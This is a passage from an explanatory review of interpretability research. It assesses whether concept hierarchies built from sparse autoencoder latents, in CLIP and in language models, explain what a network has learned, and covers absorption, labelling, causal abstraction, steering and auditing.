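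The extra depth from nested sparsity is also less impressive than it first appears. Children at level 2 were clearly more specific than their parents at level 1, but specificity changed little further down. For about 1,700 latents, more than half of the images that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both. Most of these latents are at the lower levels, and many may be near-duplicates. If so, part of the hierarchy's depth comes from several versions of one concept rather than finer distinctions.

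### Angels among the birds

The hierarchies from nested sparsity include some convincing examples. One groups several kinds of bird under a general bird latent and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. The group also includes angels, presumably because they have wings and feathers. An egg is not a kind of chicken and an angel is not a kind of bird, so even this example mixes is-a links with other relations.

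In CLIP, a latent for "pool" is the parent of latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and the billiards latent has two children of its own. A swimming pool and a billiard table look very different, but English uses "pool" for both, and CLIP learned from captions. The group therefore accurately describes how CLIP arranges these images, but it isn't a category of things in the world. The sibling score doesn't reveal this problem because it measures similarity using CLIP's own vectors, which already place the two kinds of pool close together.

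Other groups are poor. One parent responds mainly to birds in flight against an open sky, and its children respond to the moon, plants and birds, probably only because these occur in similar pictures. Another parent, "Moroccan", has several child latents, some of which respond to placeholder images from websites.

### What the graph-building method leaves out

The rule that links latents uses only one of the seven requirements, activation implication. All the hierarchies built this way therefore score well on that requirement, and we can learn little about the autoencoders from that score. More importantly, the rule can't detect links that absorption has hidden. In the earlier example, "bird" is never active on owls, so the rule doesn't link the "bird" and "owl" latents, although every owl is a bird. The ordinary autoencoder's hierarchy contains about a third of its latents, and absorption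 may be why some of the others are missing.

A rule based on dictionary entries could recover such links. The absorbing "owl" entry is p + q, and its cosine with the "bird" entry p is 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the asymmetry that absorption leaves. The child's decoder entry contains the parent's direction, while the parent's encoder direction points partly away from the child's. They note that this asymmetry could have other causes.

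The rule can also make one latent the parent of its near-duplicate. If one latent is active on 100 images and another on 80 of the same images, the first becomes the parent of the second, whether the second represents a narrower concept or is a less sensitive copy of the first.

Matching pursuit reconstructed CLIP's vectors best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for the ordinary autoencoder, but it produced no hierarchy under the original linking rule. After it chooses one entry and subtracts it, similar entries have little left to explain, so they rarely become active. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by a similarity measure instead, matching pursuit produced a hierarchy of 504 latents. The lack of a hierarchy was therefore due to the original rule, but the new hierarchy was not sensible. When a child was active, its parent was active only 12% of the time,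 and just 3% of children were more specific than their parents.

For the other designs, the comparison was more robust. Changing the 90% threshold affected the size of the hierarchies and some activation scores but left the ranking of the autoencoders largely the same. Changing the clean-up steps, which remove small fragments and latents with very many children, had similar effects. The alternative similarity measure lowered the activation scores without changing the main trends. All the comparisons counted only the 64 most active latents on each input, so a weakly active parent that fell just outside the 64 was treated as inactive.

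### Dictionaries without basic units

A hierarchy also depends on which latents the dictionary contains. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders do not find canonical units, basic features that every good autoencoder would recover. If they did, researchers could ask how the model arranges those units. Bussmann and colleagues reported that when they doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The others covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but with fewer latents active at a time.

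If the latents in a 10,000-latent dictionary were basic units, a 20,000-latent dictionary should keep them and add 10,000 new ones. By Leask and colleagues' figure, only about 6,700 would be new, and the other 13,300 would divide up what the original 10,000 already covered. Larger dictionaries therefore add concepts that smaller ones miss and also divide up existing ones differently.

Larger dictionaries don't produce indivisible units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary entries of the first and found that many entries were combinations of more basic "meta-latents". Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind, in which an entry for Einstein broke down into components that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Sparsity can also merge independent features that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into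 a single entry for red triangles.

These decompositions may help find hierarchies. Einstein was a physicist, so "physicist" is a parent of "Einstein" in the is-a sense, and an Einstein latent that has absorbed "physicist" should contain the "physicist" direction. Similarly, a second autoencoder might separate the absorbing entry p + q into "bird" and an owl refinement. But "starts with E" is also a component of the Einstein latent, so a person still has to decide which components belong in a hierarchy of concepts.

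Latents can be meaningful without being canonical units, since a coarse dictionary and a fine one can both describe a model accurately. But without canonical units, the number of levels and the concepts that appear at each depend partly on the researcher's settings. In the Matryoshka design, the researcher chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that this design also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

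Grandien and colleagues found that the size and depth of their hierarchies varied little between runs. With nested sparsity on CLIP, for example, the hierarchy had 3,341 latents, with a standard deviation of 19. They take this as a sign that the learned structure is not sensitive to training, but two runs could produce hierarchies of the same size with different concepts and links. A stricter test would match latents across runs by the images that activate them and count how many keep the same parent.

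## Whether a hierarchy explains what a system has learned

A hierarchy could come out the same in every training run and still fail to explain the model, because its labels are misleading or because the model doesn't use its links. Bykov (2026), in *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis on vision networks, describes it as generally unknown which concepts these networks encode and how they use them to make decisions. Treating a recovered hierarchy as an explanation requires five premises:

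1. Its nodes mean what their labels say.
2. Its links match relations that the model uses.
3. It covers enough of the model's behaviour.
4. Another method or training run would give a similar hierarchy.
5. A person can use it to predict or change what the model does.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A hierarchy might have accurate labels but spurious links, or it might correctly describe how a model handles birds and leave out nearly everything else.

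### What a label has to predict

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with nested dictionaries on CLIP's vectors for individual image patches. For 908 of its 8,192 latents, they showed people recruited online five top images with the active regions highlighted. Participants rated more than half of these latents as mostly or completely consistent.

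Such ratings show whether a latent's strongest examples have something in common, but a label also implies which other inputs the latent responds to. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring a language model's latents, describes a user who was looking for superheroes and found a second latent close to the superhero one. This second latent responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules, so it seems to represent entertainment franchises. Someone who labelled it "heroes" would wrongly expect it to respond to Hercules.

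A stricter test is to have people predict activations from the label. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants saw five top images for a latent, wrote down what they thought it represented, and then estimated whether its activation on various images was low, medium or high. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two latents, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. At that rate, one person would need about 1,700 hours to check the 8,192 latents of Wittenmayer and colleagues, so researchers often give this work to a language model.

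Some labels also depend on the links between nodes. In a nested dictionary, later entries add only what earlier ones leave out. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a latent by finding the word whose CLIP vector is most similar to its dictionary entry. For one latent that responded to baked potatoes, that word was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. When they added the entries of the latent's parents, such as "potatoes", the closest label became "baked potato".

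For example, suppose the parent's entry is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1), and that the word vectors are (0.2, 1) for "Inspiron" and (1, 1) for "baked potato". The child's entry alone has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with "Inspiron" and 0.71 with "baked potato". Adding the parent's entry gives (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.83 with "Inspiron" and 1 with "baked potato". A missing or mistaken link can therefore produce a wrong label even if the latent is coherent.

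Wrong labels are among the easier faults to fix in a labelled hierarchy. A person can test a label on new inputs, including some that activate the latent only weakly, and then narrow or replace the label. But this only fixes labels that someone checks, and a large hierarchy has thousands of labels.

### Links that look right to people

Wittenmayer and colleagues introduced the linking rule that Grandien and colleagues later used, in which one latent is another's parent if it is nearly always active when the other is. Wittenmayer and colleagues applied the rule to single image patches because applying it to whole images can link unrelated things. For example, a latent for fields might become the parent of a latent for cows just because photographs of cows usually show a field.

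To evaluate the links, the researchers asked people to rate how well two latents were related, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pairs included 990 links from the hierarchy and 110 random pairs. Participants rated most of the links as mostly or fully related. The researchers excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task. This leaves more careful answers, but it also guarantees that no random pair scores above 3, so the gap between linked and random pairs is partly a result of the exclusions.

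Two concepts can be closely related without either being the parent of the other, so the researchers also tested the direction of the links. They gave the language model GPT-5.5 images for 1,000 linked pairs and asked which concept, if either, was the child. It judged both concepts to be coherent in 727 pairs and found a clear direction in 376 of those. The direction matched the hierarchy in 300 of the 376 (80%). That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the 300 matches are only 30% of the sampled links. Under the instructions, both a golden retriever and a tail counted as children of "dog", so the test can't distinguish is-a links from part-of links.

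These ratings measure whether a link makes sense to a person or another model, not whether the network uses it. In *CHAIN*, Wang, Cui and Wang (2020) estimated links by intervening on the network. For a given photograph, they switched off different sets of units in an earlier layer, recorded how much a concept in a later layer weakened, and calculated how much each earlier unit contributed. But they looked for colours only in the earliest of five layers, and for materials, parts, objects and scenes in successively later ones. An explanation built this way always runs from scenes down to colours, even if the network detects some objects early, as AlexNet seemed to do in its second layer.

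### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more general test for neural networks, called causal abstraction, from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. It compares the network with a high-level model, a short algorithm with named intermediate steps. The algorithm explains the network if changing one of its steps always leads to the same answer as changing the matching part of the network.

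In one task, the input is two pairs of symbols. The answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm compares the symbols within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. The table shows the answer this algorithm predicts if we replace the first pair's result with the one from a different run.

| Run | Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
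|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source | A B D D | no | yes | no |
| Base, with first result from source | A A B C | no (copied) | no | yes |

To test the network, a researcher runs it on both inputs and copies the part of the activations thought to hold the first comparison from the source run into the base run. If the network now answers "yes", it matches the algorithm. Each input on its own has the answer "no", so the network can't pass by carrying over the source's answer.

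The swap can also rule out a rival algorithm. Suppose the copied activations hold the first symbol rather than the result of a comparison. The first symbol is A in both runs, so copying it should leave the answer as "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer. Lindsey and colleagues used the same logic with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Sacramento" after they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones.

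A comparison result may be spread over many units, so researchers first have to find it using an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates, a few of which should hold the result. They swap those coordinates and then run the map backwards to get activations that the network can continue from. Geiger and colleagues train the map to make the swaps succeed and restrict it to rotations and similar linear functions.

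### When every algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction and let the map be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to every answer. The network also needs enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

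For example, a layer might have only four possible states, one for each combination of results in the two comparisons. The map can then be a lookup table that pairs each state with its combination. To perform the swap above, we look up the base run's state, which gives (yes, no), and replace the first result to get (no, no). We then look up the state for that combination and let the network continue from there. Because the network solves the task, it answers "yes", the right answer when both pairs are unequal. The swap succeeds however the four states are arranged in the layer.

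A real layer might hold only a scrambled copy of the four symbols, without having compared any of them. A sufficiently flexible map can still make the comparison, store the result in a coordinate of its own, and, after the swap, produce activations that lead to the required answer. The map, not the network, then carries out that step of the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for a small network that had learned a version of the four-symbol task. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, while linear maps worked well for early layers but much less well for the third. From the linear maps alone, one might conclude that the comparisons take place early and are harder to access later. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

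The test was repeated on Pythia language models. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before saying whom Kristi gave something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Non-linear maps scored 100% on the test with randomly weighted models, even though these models can't do the task.

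A natural response is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as expected if the maps measure what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may contribute part of the solution to the task.

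*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) frames the problem as deciding which operations on a network may count as evidence. It notes that no one has found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but they may miss some variables.

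Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and the map failed on sentences with different names. A map that captured how the model itself represents who gave something to whom should not depend on the names. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding one may amount to memorising the inputs.

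This problem affects hierarchies of latents less than the proof might suggest, because a latent's direction is linear and the autoencoder learns it by reconstructing activations, not by making swaps succeed. If switching off "bird" has the predicted effect on new images, and the same procedure fails on a network with random weights, that is good evidence for the link.

### How much of the behaviour a hierarchy covers

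One way to measure coverage is to use the hierarchy as a substitute for the network. *Cause and Effect* (2021) trains classifiers to detect chosen concepts in a network's activations, then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answers from those concepts. If the tree gives the same answer as the network for 90 out of 100 photographs, its fidelity is 90%. The tree should copy even the network's mistakes, because its purpose is to describe the network. The paper acknowledges that the concepts may not include all the information the network uses.

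For latents, researchers can also check how much of the activations a dictionary reconstructs. The autoencoder of Wittenmayer and colleagues explained about 73% of the variance in the patch vectors. A linear classifier using its latents correctly identified 78.9% of ImageNet photographs, while one using CLIP's own vectors identified 80.2%. On photographs of places, the latents scored 55.4% and CLIP's vectors 55.1%. The unexplained variance therefore matters little for these two tasks, though it could matter for others.

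Accounting for most of a network's answers doesn't reveal how the network is organised internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activations can be displayed as a picture in the same way.

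The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. The researchers trained the second network, which had the same design but started with random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, the units' activations are symmetrical from an early layer, and separate units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's activations form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in no clearly meaningful way. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they display, but they say these are broadly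 representative, and they published the full set.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The paper hypothesises that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large models too.

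The absolute value function illustrates fracture. One network computes |x| and multiplies it by a weight w. Another computes u · max(0, x) + v · max(0, −x), handling positive and negative inputs separately. If all the weights are 1, both networks output 2 for x = 2 and x = −2. Raising w to 1.5 changes both of the first network's outputs to 3. Raising u to 1.5 changes the second network's output to 3 for x = 2 but leaves it at 2 for x = −2. Only the first network represents the symmetry in a single place.

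A hierarchy with "skull" at the top and "eyes" and "mouth" below it would fit both pictures but describe only the Picbreeder network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention. A substitute model should therefore match the network on ordinary inputs and also predict what happens when someone changes the network.

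One objection is that the trained network's features may be directions that combine many units, in which case pictures of single units would look disordered whatever the network had learned. Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a different set of directions, and also changed all the weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder skull varied in meaningful ways. A more flexible method might find order that these tests missed, but given the results of Sutter and colleagues, researchers would have to check that the method hadn't created that order.

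The evidence for large models is much weaker. The skull networks are tiny, and Picbreeder's users chose among variations of each image, which probably favoured networks that change in ways people find meaningful. For language models, Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, from 2020. In three attempts at each sum, it always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese make 10 animals. They take this as a sign that the model adds different objects in different ways. But a single adding mechanism could also make this mistake if its inputs differed slightly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same features for adding 4 and 5 seemed to serve both a plain sum and a step in a longer calculation, so at least some newer models reuse such mechanisms.

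No practical explanation covers everything a large model does, and none needs to. A hierarchy of bird concepts can be accurate for birds without covering cars. Relying on a partial explanation is reasonable if researchers state which behaviour the hierarchy is meant to explain and measure how much of that behaviour it covers.

### When methods disagree

Autoencoders have no canonical units, so two methods are already unlikely to produce the same hierarchy, and they can also differ in their rules for linking latents. Wittenmayer and colleagues link two latents if the parent is active in at least 75% of the child's cases, while Grandien and colleagues require 90%, so a parent active in 80% of its child's cases would be linked only under the first rule. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose 75% by inspecting the hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. This is a sensible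 way to get a readable result, but because they chose the threshold by looking at the links, the links' plausibility is weaker evidence that the model is organised that way.

Algorithms have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several different algorithms can match one network. In the four-symbol task, the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons fitted the trained network, but so did one that stores only the first comparison and does the rest in a single step.

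Those two algorithms don't conflict, because the second is a coarser description of the same process. Two hierarchies can be compatible in the same way, like WordNet's zoological and domestic routes from "dog" to "animal". So the premise is too strong if it requires every method to produce the same tree.

Disagreement between two hierarchies matters when they predict different results. Suppose one places "egg" under "chicken" and another places it under "breakfast", and both are supposed to show which features the model uses to compute others. Suppressing the chicken feature should weaken the egg feature only if the first hierarchy is right. Researchers can settle such disagreements by testing links with interventions like this one and keeping those that pass, whichever method proposed them.

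### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even an accurate hierarchy may be of little use if a simpler method works as well. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help to classify text from a language model's activations. They chose difficult conditions, including small training sets, mislabelled examples, and test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard classifiers did not consistently improve results.

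Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. In the same year, Wu and colleagues found that asking for the desired content in the prompt worked better than steering by activating latents. Arad and colleagues replied that the choice of latents matters. Some latents respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output, and excluding these made steering two to three times as effective.

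These studies tested individual latents, not the links between them. Testing whether a hierarchy helps requires comparing it with a flat dictionary of the same size. Wittenmayer and colleagues did this for classification. The classifier identified 78.8% of ImageNet photographs with nested dictionaries and 78.9% with an otherwise similar flat dictionary. On images of places, both scored 55.6%. The nested structure hardly affected accuracy, so its value has to come from making the model easier to understand or control.

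### Steering through a parent

Grandien and colleagues describe the hope that a hierarchy will make models easier to edit. Someone who wants a model to ignore birds has to find and change every bird latent in a flat dictionary, but with a hierarchy they could choose "bird" and have the program change its descendants automatically.

Wittenmayer and colleagues show that steering single concepts can work. They connected their latents to a language model that writes captions. For a photograph with a cake and a drink, removing the cake concept took the cake out of the caption and left the drink, and removing the drink concept did the reverse. These are examples, not a measured success rate, and neither changes a parent concept together with its children.

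Steering through a parent requires more of the dictionary. Without absorption, switching off "bird" leaves the owl refinement on, so the program must also switch off "owl", which it can find using a correct hierarchy. But if "owl" has absorbed "bird", switching off "bird" has no effect on owls, and the usual linking rule doesn't link the two, so the program leaves "owl" on.

A good test would switch off "bird" and all its descendants, then count how often captions still mention owls or ducks and how often they wrongly omit the tree behind the bird. It should compare these results with those from switching off the entries found by searching a flat list of labels for bird names, and with those from instructing the captioning model not to mention birds. If the flat list works as well, the hierarchy's links add nothing to steering.

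Editing parents in language models has had mixed success, as Sakata and colleagues showed. Grandien and colleagues recommend different measures for different uses. When exploring what a model has learned, the most important measures are whether the concepts are coherent and whether the children are more specific than their parents. Whether parents and children are active together matters most for steering with concepts already known to make sense.

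### What would count as success

Debugging requires the least from a hierarchy. Suppose a hierarchy shows that a network's owl feature depends on a feature for branches. The network should then miss owls on rooftops and mistake some bare branches for owls. If new photographs confirm this, and weakening the link corrects those errors without causing others, the hierarchy has succeeded as a debugging tool, even if many of its other links are wrong. Bykov's thesis describes finding such spurious correlations as one use of its methods. To be useful, the hierarchy should also reveal the fault faster or more reliably than sorting the network's mistakes by hand would.

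An auditor often needs to show that a model doesn't do something, such as use an applicant's ethnicity in lending decisions. One correct link in the hierarchy can't show this. Neither can the lack of a node called "ethnicity", because the dictionary may have missed the feature or split it among latents for names and neighbourhoods. So auditing depends heavily on the hierarchy's coverage of what the model has learned. A fair test would be to train some models to use ethnicity and others not to, without telling the auditors which are which. The hierarchy would pass if auditors who had it missed fewer of the models that use ethnicity than auditors with only standard tools, without wrongly flagging more of the others.

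To provide scientific understanding, a hierarchy must predict the results of interventions not used to build it, and predict them better than rival explanations do. One example is the inheritance test for is-a links, which checks whether changing an owl's category also changes the properties it inherits. Word co-occurrence alone gives no reason to expect that change. The prediction should also hold in separately trained models, even if their latents, labels and number of levels differ.
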